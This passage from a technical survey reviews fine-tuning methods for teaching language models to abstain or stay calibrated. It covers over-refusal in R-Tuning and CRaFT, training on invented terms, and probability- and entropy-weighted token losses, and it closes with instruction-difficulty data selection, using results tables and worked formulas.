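Starting from CalibSFT also improved both measures with four other reinforcement learning methods. CalibSFT alone changed accuracy by only about one point in either direction. On general questions, it reduced the ECE, but the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had learned to state lower confidence, which corrected its average overconfidence, but it had not learned to identify its errors outside mathematics.

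### Meta's procedure for Llama 3

Meta described how it used plain abstention in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report on the Llama 3 models. Its principle was that training after pre-training should align a model to know what it knows, instead of adding knowledge. The procedure works as follows:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
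3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, with the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, which becomes training data.

Requiring consistent failure avoids training the model to refuse questions that it sometimes gets right. Because the passages come from the pre-training data, the procedure also identifies facts that the model has seen but cannot produce. Some of these may be the stored but inaccessible facts that Calderon and colleagues describe.

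Pre-training data can be wrong or contradictory, so Meta also collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common. Meta's report describes the procedure but does not measure its effect on the finished model.

### Why models refuse questions they could answer

Over-refusal is the main drawback of plain abstention. *KARL* (2026) reports that R-Tuning and two related methods made models abstain more but significantly reduced accuracy compared with prompting the original model.

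Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. One, which they call static conflict, occurs when questions with similar internal representations have opposite labels. For example, a model may correctly answer which city O'Hare airport is in but fail on Chicago Rockford airport. The training target is then an answer for the first question and "I don't know" for the second, so the model may learn to refuse both. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs when they compared the representations of questions with opposite labels. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, similarly attribute noisy labels near the boundary of a model's knowledge to sorting questions by accuracy.

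Dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while its labels stay fixed. In one example, the model at first gives the wrong number of Scottish league football teams whose names end in "United". After some training it gets the number right, but the target is still "I don't know". To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The model improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had given the right option less than 50% probability. It did not necessarily come to know all of these answers, but the result shows that a model can get better at a question without training on its answer.

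Their remedy, CRaFT, addresses both conflicts:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. For short answers, certainty is the average similarity among ten sampled responses.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions that it answers correctly and with high certainty, then measure again.
3. Drop the unknown questions on which the copy did not get worse, because further training might make them known.
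4. From the rest, keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest, and change the targets of the unknown ones to "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the original model on this set.

The certainty rule tends to drop questions on which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, so the tuned model gets little training in abstaining when it is confidently wrong.

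Each cell in the table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models tested on MMLU and TriviaQA were trained on other questions from the same dataset. The TriviaQA models were also tested on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries that they were not trained on.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
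| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 |
| Plain refusal tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

These figures do not support Zhu and colleagues' claim that CRaFT fixes over-refusal. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT refused more questions than plain refusal tuning in seven of the eight comparisons, and gave fewer correct answers. However, it removed proportionally more wrong answers.

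They judge the methods by a single score:

score = correct − wrong × (original model's correct / original model's wrong)

A model that refused questions at random would score zero, so a positive score means the model refuses selectively. On TriviaQA, where a wrong answer cancels out two correct ones, CRaFT scores 21.5, plain refusal tuning 18.8 and the prompt 12.0. On Natural Questions, the new collection, the prompt does best with 5.0, although it is the simplest method, and CRaFT scores only 0.4.

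The evidence for each half of the remedy also varies by task. On MMLU, the score was 20.4 with neither half. Selecting by certainty alone gave 27.2, dropping only the questions that might become known gave 25.0, and doing both gave 34.0. On TriviaQA, selecting by certainty alone lowered the score from 18.8 to 12.8.

Methods that refuse different numbers of questions are hard to compare. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing models at the same answer rate. It compares a model trained to abstain by reinforcement learning with its starting model, which abstains whenever a confidence score falls below a threshold. The trained model made fewer errors at the same answer rate, but the study attributes this to better answers rather than better choices of when to abstain. If the same holds for SFT, a builder should check whether a simple confidence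 threshold would work as well before relabelling any data.

### How many targets should express uncertainty

The share of uncertain targets affects how readily a model abstains. Cross-entropy training makes this relation fairly exact. Suppose a share s of the targets are "I don't know", and the model detects some sign of unfamiliarity that appears in a fraction a of those examples and a fraction b of the others. The best prediction when the sign is present is

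P("I don't know") = s × a / [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

If a question has no feature that is more common among the answered training examples or the "I don't know" examples, a well-trained model would give "I don't know" a probability equal to its share of the training targets. CRaFT's training sets, and those of the plain refusal tuning it was compared with, had four "I don't know" targets for every answer, so the model would give "I don't know" an 80% probability on a borderline question with no such feature. It would be as likely to answer as to abstain only if the question had a feature four times as common among the answered examples. With equal numbers of each target, a borderline question without an informative feature would get 50%.

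This suggests that the 4:1 ratio caused some of the over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues kept the ratio fixed, so their results cannot confirm this. Becker and colleagues ran the closest test. With fewer refusals in its training data, their model refused far fewer biographies but lost most of its gain in factual accuracy.

The formula also implies that the share of "I don't know" examples in the training set should resemble the share of unknown questions in use. If users mostly ask about things the model knows, a training set dominated by "I don't know" will make the model too cautious. When reinforcement learning follows SFT, the builder can adjust the model's caution later. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. It also reports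 that supervised training on abstention beforehand, if applied carefully, can help the model abstain on more of the questions where it should.

### Training on invented terms

Asking about things that do not exist also avoids labels that conflict or go out of date. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) built HypoTermInstruct, a dataset of questions that pair a real term with an invented one, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", along with questions about real terms only. They checked each invented term against three search engines and a large collection of pre-training text. Three stronger models wrote the targets, which explain the real term and state that the other is unknown. These labels work for any base model without probing it first, and the targets contain no facts about the invented terms for the model to memorise.

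Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They used 100 random combinations of training settings, and ran each one with and without HypoTermInstruct. Where they included it, it replaced 12.9% of a general instruction dataset, so the total number of examples stayed the same. The table shows the median change in percentage points:

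| Model | Handling of invented terms | FActScore | MMLU | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +25.0 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Over-refusal hardly increased. On questions about real terms, explicit admissions of ignorance rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Answers that did not address the terms fell by more, so the share of substantive answers rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

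Gemma became much better at handling invented terms, but its FActScore on real people rose by less than one point. In biographies of the singer Liam Payne, both versions of one model wrongly called him an actor. The ordinary version went on to invent an acting career, while the version trained on invented terms stopped there. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel chose this example from the pair of models with the largest difference, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

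Their examination of the models' activations may help explain the weak transfer. The direction that separates real from invented terms was almost perpendicular to the one that separates easy from hard questions. They take this as good news, because a model could learn to doubt without losing knowledge. But it could also mean that recognising an invented name is a different skill from recognising a gap in one's knowledge of a real person. Unrelated directions in spaces with so many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the measurement only weakly supports either reading.

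### Does the model learn its own limits?

A model trained to express doubt might be detecting what it does not know, or it might have learned which questions look hard. The questions it does not know are usually the ones that look hard, so it could do well on ordinary tests either way.

Some evidence suggests that models have real self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that the untuned LLaMA-13B correctly answered 78.5% of the questions their tuned version attempted, compared with 41.5% of all the questions. On new domains, it answered 69.0% and 34.5% correctly. The tuned model therefore tended to attempt questions that the untuned model could already answer, even on subjects outside the training data. *Do I Know This Entity?* describes internal signals for known and unknown entities that are a plausible mechanism for this.

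But the same study shows that much of this could be general difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues put the training questions to GPT-3.5, its answers varied more on the questions labelled uncertain than on those labelled certain in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The labels came from much smaller LLaMA models, yet the questions labelled uncertain were also harder for GPT-3.5. A model could do well on such data by learning which kinds of questions are hard for any model, such as those about obscure people or complicated law.

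R-Tuning models also refused at least 87% of questions with false premises or invented concepts, while most models trained by ordinary SFT answered them. Zhang and colleagues included no matching answerable questions in those tests, so the high refusal rates could partly reflect a general tendency to refuse odd questions.

After training on five datasets at once, R-Tuning improved average precision on HaluEval by 1 to 5 points. This is not a very demanding test of transfer to a new dataset, because HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, one of the five. CRaFT and CalibSFT showed less transfer, since CRaFT scored near zero on Natural Questions and CalibSFT had a lower AUROC outside mathematics.

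A sharper test would use two models that know different things. Researchers would label the same questions by whether each model can answer them, then fine-tune two copies of one model, one with its own labels and one with the other model's. They would test both copies on new questions that only one of the two original models can answer. If the copy trained on its own labels abstained more accurately, it would have learned something about its own limits. If both copies did equally well, they would have learned only what makes a question hard, and developers could reuse one set of labels for many models.

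## Weighting examples and tokens by how likely the model finds them

Developers can also leave the training text unchanged and vary how much each part contributes to the loss. Ordinary SFT weights all target tokens equally. Weighting methods usually give less weight to examples or tokens that are unfamiliar to the model or that it assigns low probability, so an unknown fact stays in the text but affects the model less.

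### Weighting whole examples

Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning, the method introduced in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, multiplies the loss on each example by a weight:

loss = −(1 / NM) Σ_i w_i Σ_t log p(token t of target i)

N is the number of examples, M is the number of tokens in a target and w_i is the weight of example i. The weight depends on the knowledge score k, the share of five sampled answers that the base model got right. The study compares three rules:

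| Knowledge score | Familiarity: (5k + 1) / 6 | Reverse familiarity: 1 − 5k / 6 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |

The familiarity rule is the default. An example the model never gets right still counts one sixth as much as one it always gets right.

When the score is 0, the method also adds a special token meaning "I don't know" after the answer. If none of the five samples gave Leeds as Clara Whitfield's birthplace, the target would be "Leeds" followed by this token, at one sixth of the full weight. The tuned model therefore still gives an answer but can mark it as doubtful.

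The researchers compared this method with ordinary SFT and a version of R-Tuning that used the same token, training Llama 3.2 3B with each. In the table, accuracy counts every correct answer, flagged or not. Unnecessary abstention is the share of correct answers that the model flags, and abstention precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong.

| Measure | Method | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
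|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | SFT | 31.0% | 20.4% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 19.7% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 18.5% | 62.6% |
| Unnecessary abstention | R-Tuning | 50.2% | 75.3% | 44.4% |
| Unnecessary abstention | Knowledge-weighted | 11.4% | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| Abstention precision | R-Tuning | 80.4% | 82.9% | 47.6% |
| Abstention precision | Knowledge-weighted | 92.1% | 91.2% | 78.3% |

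High precision is easier to achieve when most answers are wrong. On MedQA, 80.3% of the R-Tuning model's answers were wrong, so flagging answers at random would have had a precision of 80.3%, almost as high as the model's 82.9%. The knowledge-weighted model did clearly better than chance on all three datasets.

However, the knowledge-weighted model also flagged fewer wrong answers. Based on the reported figures, it flagged about 56% of them on HaluEval, 51% on MedQA and 22% on SciQ, while the R-Tuning model flagged about 90%, 90% and 74%. On SciQ, an unflagged answer was right about 67% of the time with knowledge weighting and 79% with R-Tuning. The knowledge-weighted model therefore abstained unnecessarily less often partly because it flagged fewer answers overall.

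Most of that improvement also doesn't depend on the weights. With uniform weights, unnecessary abstention had already fallen to 22.3%, 41.8% and 8.0%. This is probably due to better labels, since the method adds the token only after five failures. Without the special token, the weights still raised average accuracy slightly, from 38.0% with ordinary SFT to 39.2%.

*KaFT* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a few fixed weights instead of a graded score. It tests the model on each multiple-choice question by putting the options in ten different orders and sampling ten answers for each order. It then sorts the questions by the share of correct answers, splits them into four equal groups, and weights the groups 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1, from least to best known.

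They trained four models on medical exam questions and averaged their accuracy over six medical tests:

| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT without the least-known quarter | KaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.3% | 46.6% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 63.9% | 64.2% | 64.5% | 65.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.2% | 54.6% | 55.3% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA3-3B | 45.3% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 48.3% |

Reducing the weight of the least-known questions worked slightly better than deleting them. Zhong and colleagues chose the weights using results on medical tests, which may slightly overstate the method's benefit. But their weighting method, KaFT, also did best when they trained LLaMA3-8B on history, engineering or law, where deleting the least-known quarter of the questions did worse than ordinary SFT.

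After training on only the least-known quarter of the questions, LLaMA3-8B averaged 27.2% on the medical tests, compared with 54.4% after training on the same number of random questions. On the exam questions it had known best, it scored 25%, about what guessing among four options would give. This looks like the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe. The better calibration that Wang, Shi and colleagues found after training on unknown multiple-choice questions may therefore not come with usable accuracy on other datasets.

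Both weighting methods train hardest on what the model knows, whereas CogCalib penalises high confidence on those same examples.

### Leaving unlikely tokens out of the loss

A weight for a whole example applies equally to its facts and the wording around them. Token weights are more precise and, like a likelihood probe, need only one pass through the text.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) reports that models forgot less when they trained on answers written by a language model, which contained fewer surprising tokens. The perplexity of a single token is one divided by its probability. On MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, the human-written solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the model's own solutions had 1.16.

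Selective Token Masking removes unlikely tokens from the loss. Before training, the starting model scores every target token, and the method masks those with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which are about 20–24% of the tokens. The masked tokens stay in the text as context for predicting later ones, but the model isn't trained to produce them.

Ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7% relative to their starting values, compared with 0.2% when masking was used. Its MBPP score fell by 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and rose by 3.2% with masking. Scoring the tokens took 4.5 minutes of GPU time, compared with nearly 17 hours to generate and check the model's own solutions.

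Masking improbable tokens can still leave the model training on part of an unknown fact. If a target contains an unfamiliar surname that spans several tokens, the first token may be improbable and the rest easy to predict once the first is given. The method would mask the first token and train on the others.

### Multiplying the loss by the probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. It multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token:

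loss = −Σ_t p_t × log p_t

The training algorithm treats the first p_t as a constant when it calculates the update. The weighting comes from rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. In that form, SFT rewards the model for producing the target but divides the reward by the target's probability, so a target with a probability of 1% gets about 100 times the reward of one near 100%. Multiplying by the probability cancels that division.

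The effect is easiest to see in the target's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, show that ordinary SFT pushes this score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, while the weighted loss pushes it up in proportion to p(1 − p):

| Probability of the target token | Push under SFT | Push under Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
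|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In SFT, the gradient on a target token's logit is about ten times larger when the model gives the token a probability of 0.01 than when it gives it 0.9. In Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the gradient is about nine times larger at 0.9 than at 0.01.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning worked very well on mathematics for models that were already strong in the subject. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five tests from 21.3% to 37.2%, while SFT raised it to 23.6%. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, however, Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while SFT raised it to 36.6%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues explain that the method reinforces what the model already predicts, so it is a poor way to teach missing facts.

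Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across subjects with a loss that also gives more weight to tokens the model finds likely. The loss beat SFT on mathematics, where the two models they cite, a general Llama model and a Qwen mathematics model, gave the target tokens an average probability of about 0.8 before training. It made little difference on medical reasoning, where the average was about 0.5, and did worse than SFT on puzzles drawn in text characters, where the average was about 0.01. On mathematics, dropping tokens with a probability below 0.2 from the ordinary loss worked about as well, so much of the benefit seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens.

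### Taking the weights from the starting model

Dynamic Fine-Tuning recalculates each token's weight as the model changes, which creates a feedback loop. A token with a high probability gets a large weight, training raises its probability further, and its weight rises again.

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) observed this in a model trained on medical questions. They sorted tokens from 64 held-out examples into five groups by their probability before training. During training, probabilities in the highest groups rose close to 1, while those in the lowest fell towards zero. Ordinary SFT produced a weaker version of this pattern.

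The PriFT method takes its weights from a frozen copy of the starting model. One version weights each token by the probability that copy gives it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using these fixed weights instead of weights that change during training raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.8 percentage points, which suggests that the model's answers stayed more varied.

A test with 10,000 medical questions shows why low-probability tokens are not always expendable. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues used the frozen copy to decide which tokens LLaMA-2-7B would train on:

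| Training | Average accuracy on three medical tests |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| All tokens, equal weights | 33.4% |
| All tokens, weighted by probability | 35.8% |
| Most probable half of the tokens | 30.6% |
| Least probable half of the tokens | 35.7% |

Training on the least probable half helped almost as much as training on the full weighted set, while training on the most probable half left the model slightly worse than before. The model probably gives some medical terms a low probability at first because it has seen little medical text. PriFT's other version addresses this by selecting tokens by cumulative probability, so a token can count if it is among the model's top options, even when its own probability is low.

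### Using entropy to find conflicts

A token can have a low probability because the model spreads probability across many tokens or because it concentrates probability on a different one. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a "confident conflict" and argues that it causes most forgetting, since training must overcome a strong existing prediction.

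In a pilot experiment, they masked tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which nearly eliminated forgetting on their tests. Because masking also discards useful training, their main method uses a gradual weight:

weight = entropy of the 20 most probable tokens / ln 20

The weight is 1 when the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens and close to 0 when it is nearly certain of one. They trained three instruction-tuned models on mathematical solutions written by a larger model. The first number in each cell is the average score on mathematics and the second is the average on general tests:

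| Model | Before training | SFT | Dynamic Fine-Tuning | Entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

Entropy weighting kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and reduced forgetting. Dynamic Fine-Tuning was worse than SFT at mathematics for all three models, so its earlier gains do not carry over to every starting model and dataset.

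### A comparison on translation data

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues compared several of these methods on a different task in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (September 2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English examples. They measured translation quality, general ability on eight tests, and whether the model still followed instructions about a translation's formality, grammatical gender or length.

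| Training | Translation quality (COMET) | General ability | Following translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| SFT | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Selective Token Masking | 86.5 | 53.0 | 32.5 |
| Confident-conflict masking | 87.0 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
| Entropy weighting | 87.0 | 57.8 | 31.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |

The weighting and masking methods gave little or no protection. Elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights that matter most on a separate set of general instructions, preserved general ability far better. None of the methods in the table preserved performance on the translation instructions. Only adding matching examples to the training data did.

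Scholz and colleagues suggest that the token methods fail because they control how the model changes on translation inputs but not on other inputs. Conflict masking also masked almost no tokens, because thousands per batch met one of its two conditions but an average of only 0.36 met both.

The failure of Selective Token Masking is harder to reconcile with its success on MBPP. Wu, Tam and colleagues used a fixed perplexity threshold, and their main experiments all used LoRA, which already limits how far a model can change. Scholz and colleagues masked the least probable 25% of tokens and trained on far more data. They did not test Dynamic Fine-Tuning or PriFT.

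### What a low probability can mean

Likelihood is a poor substitute for a test of knowledge, because a token can be improbable for several reasons. Suppose three targets each contain a token with a probability of 5%:

| Target token | What the model expects | Dynamic Fine-Tuning weight | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leeds", an unknown birthplace | 5% on each of 20 towns | 0.05 | 1 |
| "inaugurated", an unusual way to say a bridge opened | 5% on each of 20 verbs | 0.05 | 1 |
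| "85", correcting a false belief about dark matter | 95% on "27", 5% on "85" | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Selective Token Masking would drop all three, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning would give all three the same small weight. Entropy weighting separates the third from the others, but in a way that does not suit calibration. It gives full weight to the unknown birthplace and almost none to the correction, although confident mistakes most need correcting. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects confident errors and is unsuitable for replacing outdated facts.

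*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines the two signals by comparing the target's rank among the model's predictions with the rank expected given the model's uncertainty. A word such as "essentially", which could easily be "basically", gets a modest weight, while a wrong digit where the model is sure gets a large one. This method handles corrections better than entropy weighting does, but it still can't distinguish an unknown town from an unusual verb when the model's predictions have the same shape for both.

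Another signal is how quickly the model learns a token. *Forgetting* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of the model on a sample of the data and measures how much each token's loss changes. An unusual phrase that recurs throughout the dataset should soon become predictable, while an isolated fact, such as one person's birthplace, should not. But the method then trains the model to give lower probability to the 20–30% of tokens with the worst scores. If those tokens state isolated facts, the model could learn to avoid true answers.

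A builder who wants to lower the weight of only the unknown facts therefore needs a probe such as the separate questions Becker and colleagues ask about each claim. She could then lower the weight of the tokens that state claims the model failed on and leave the other tokens at full weight.

### What the weights should do to calibration

The main results for all these methods concern accuracy, forgetting or abstention, not ECE. Yu and colleagues use "calibration" in their title to mean adjusting a token's probability for the model's entropy, not matching confidence to accuracy. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* calls its model's expressions of uncertainty well calibrated, but its evidence is how often the model flags right and wrong answers.

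In theory, most of these weights should make a model overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that cross-entropy promotes calibration when the training data represent the task. But adding weight to targets to which a model already gives high probability trains it as if those targets were more common than they are.

Suppose a model gives 70% to its favoured answer and 30% to one alternative on a large class of questions, and is right 70% of the time. It is calibrated. If it cannot tell the questions apart, the best prediction under a fixed weight w(y) is proportional to q(y) × w(y), where q(y) is the share of questions whose right answer is y. This gives the following predictions:

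| Loss | Predicted probability of the favoured answer | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70% | 70% |
| Entropy weighting | 70% | 70% |
| Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning, familiarity rule | 81% | 70% |
| PriFT, probability version | 84% | 70% |
| Selective Token Masking | 100% | 70% |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 100% | 70% |

Entropy weighting leaves the prediction unchanged because its weight is the same whichever answer is the target. PriFT weights each answer by its original probability, which gives 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the prediction by the same amount. Selective Token Masking removes every target at 30%, so only the more likely answer remains in the data. Under Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the average update to the more likely answer is 0.4 × p(1 − p), where p is that answer's current probability, and it stays positive until p reaches 100%.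 The figure for Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning assumes that the probe samples answers at the model's own probabilities.

These are predictions about where long training would lead, and a short run would go only part of the way. The evidence so far confirms sharpening but has not yet shown miscalibration. Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning moved more of the training tokens into both the highest and the lowest probability ranges. Many of the tokens in the lowest range were punctuation and words such as "the", which matter little to whether an answer is right.

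The closest measurements come from other kinds of training. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.210 when reinforcement learning caused a model's entropy to collapse, and 0.125 when a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) tested image classifiers with several losses, including mean absolute error, whose gradient has the same form as that of Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The classifier trained with mean absolute error was overconfident in its most confident predictions, but so was one trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so the loss may not be the cause.

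Sharper predictions can be better calibrated if accuracy is high enough to match. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small text classifier had an average confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.018 after training all its weights. With LoRA, its average confidence was lower, at about 0.8, but its ECE was higher, at about 0.15. Dynamic Fine-Tuning may have had a similar effect in mathematics, where accuracy rose a great deal. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell slightly, so any increase in confidence would have made the model more overconfident or less underconfident.

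A builder who tries one of these losses should compare the trained model's ECE with that of a model trained by ordinary SFT on the same data, as well as with the base model's. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that ordinary SFT can raise confidence without improving the answers.

Token weights also don't make the wording more cautious. If the method masks "1931" in the earlier bridge example, the model still learns the unhedged wording around the date.

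## What perplexity and instruction-difficulty scores select

Many teams already fine-tune on a subset of an instruction dataset to save computation or improve the responses. The scores they use to choose examples don't measure what the base model knows, but they can still change how much of the training data is unknown to it. Selecting difficult examples may bring in more unknown facts, while selecting text to which the model assigns high probability should bring in fewer.

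### Two scores from the same loss

Both scores are computed from the loss L(A|Q), the model's average negative log-probability per token for the target answer A given the instruction Q. The answer's perplexity is exp(L(A|Q)), so a loss of 1.8 gives a perplexity of about 6.0 and a loss of 0.5 gives about 1.6.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, argue that a high loss may reflect the answer's text rather than the difficulty of following the instruction. Their instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score therefore divides the loss by L(A), the loss on the same answer without the instruction:

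IFD = L(A|Q) / L(A)

A score near 1 means that the instruction barely helped the model predict the answer. Three invented examples show what this can mean:

| Instruction | Loss with instruction | Loss on answer alone | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say who an obscure engineer was | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Write a short story | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Correct the punctuation in a sentence | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

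The engineer's name doesn't help a model that has never encountered her. The story scores the same because many different stories would fit the instruction. Selecting examples with high scores keeps both, although only the first contains a fact that is new to the model. *D3* (2025) raises a similar problem with selecting by loss, which can be high just because an answer has many valid wordings.

IFD can also miss unknown facts. If the target is "Clara Whitfield was born in Leeds", a question about her birthplace makes most of those words easy to predict, so the score may be low even though the model can't name the town.

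### What high-IFD selection keeps

Li, Zhang and colleagues briefly trained LLaMA-7B on about 1,000 varied examples so that it could follow instructions, then used it to score the 52,002 examples in Alpaca. They dropped examples that scored above 1, where the instruction made the answer less likely, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring 5% of the dataset. In 100 comparisons with a model trained on all of Alpaca, human judges preferred the resulting model's responses 49 times and the full-data model's 26 times.

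The most common requests in the top 5% by IFD score were for stories, lists and explanations of concepts, while those in the bottom 5% were for rewriting or editing sentences. IFD therefore selects largely by type of task. Replacing editing tasks with explanations may add unknown facts, but it also adds known ones, and stories need few facts of either kind.

The models that gave better-liked responses did not always score higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge. LLaMA-7B scored 36.5% after training on the selected 5% of the data, compared with 41.7% after training on all of it. LLaMA2-7B scored about three points lower with selected data, while LLaMA2-13B scored nearly two points higher. These comparisons don't separate the effect of selecting difficult examples from that of training on far fewer.

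Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, made scoring cheaper by using GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters. This took 8 minutes, compared with 161 for LLaMA2-7B. They then trained LLaMA2-7B on 5% of Alpaca and had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with those of the full-data model. A score of 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses:

| How they chose the 5% | Score against full data |
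|---|---|
| IFD from LLaMA2-7B | 1.30 |
| IFD from GPT-2 | 1.13 |
| At random | 0.94 |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 0.26 |

The two models ranked Alpaca's examples similarly, with a correlation of 0.68, but their top 5% overlapped by only 28%. Like knowledge labels, difficulty scores may not transfer between models. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) warns that scoring with a different model can make the tuned model's responses worse.

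*Superfiltering* also changes the formula, dividing perplexities instead of losses. The result, exp(L(A|Q) − L(A)), depends on the difference between the losses. Losses of 1.8 and 2.0 give 0.82, while losses of 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.90, although the original IFD is 0.9 for both pairs. The two versions can therefore select different examples, so a builder needs to know which one a tool uses.

IFD is still used. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) uses it as the main selection score in a post-training pipeline, and *Quality over Quantity* (2026) drops code examples with an IFD score of 1 or more.

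For factual data, that cut-off could remove useful corrections. Suppose a model is asked what share of all matter is dark matter, and it wrongly predicts 27%. It gives the correct answer, "85%", a probability of 0.5% after the question and 1% without it. The losses are 5.3 with the question and 4.6 without it, so the IFD is 1.15, which is above the cut-off, and the filter drops the correct answer. Earlier results from Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that training on such corrections reduces overconfidence.

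### Difficulty scores compared with random selection

*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five difficulty scores, including high perplexity, on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection often matched or beat the scores. The more a subset's mix of examples differed from the full dataset's, the lower the model's accuracy tended to be, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

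They also selected from 50,000 examples of Tülu 3, a varied instruction dataset. A model trained on a high-perplexity 1% of the data scored 11.5% on a set of reasoning problems, compared with 47.4% for one trained on a random 1%. When the subsets were 25% of the data, the two scores were almost equal. Taking one example from each of many clusters of similar examples worked better than random selection on most of the Tülu 3 tests.

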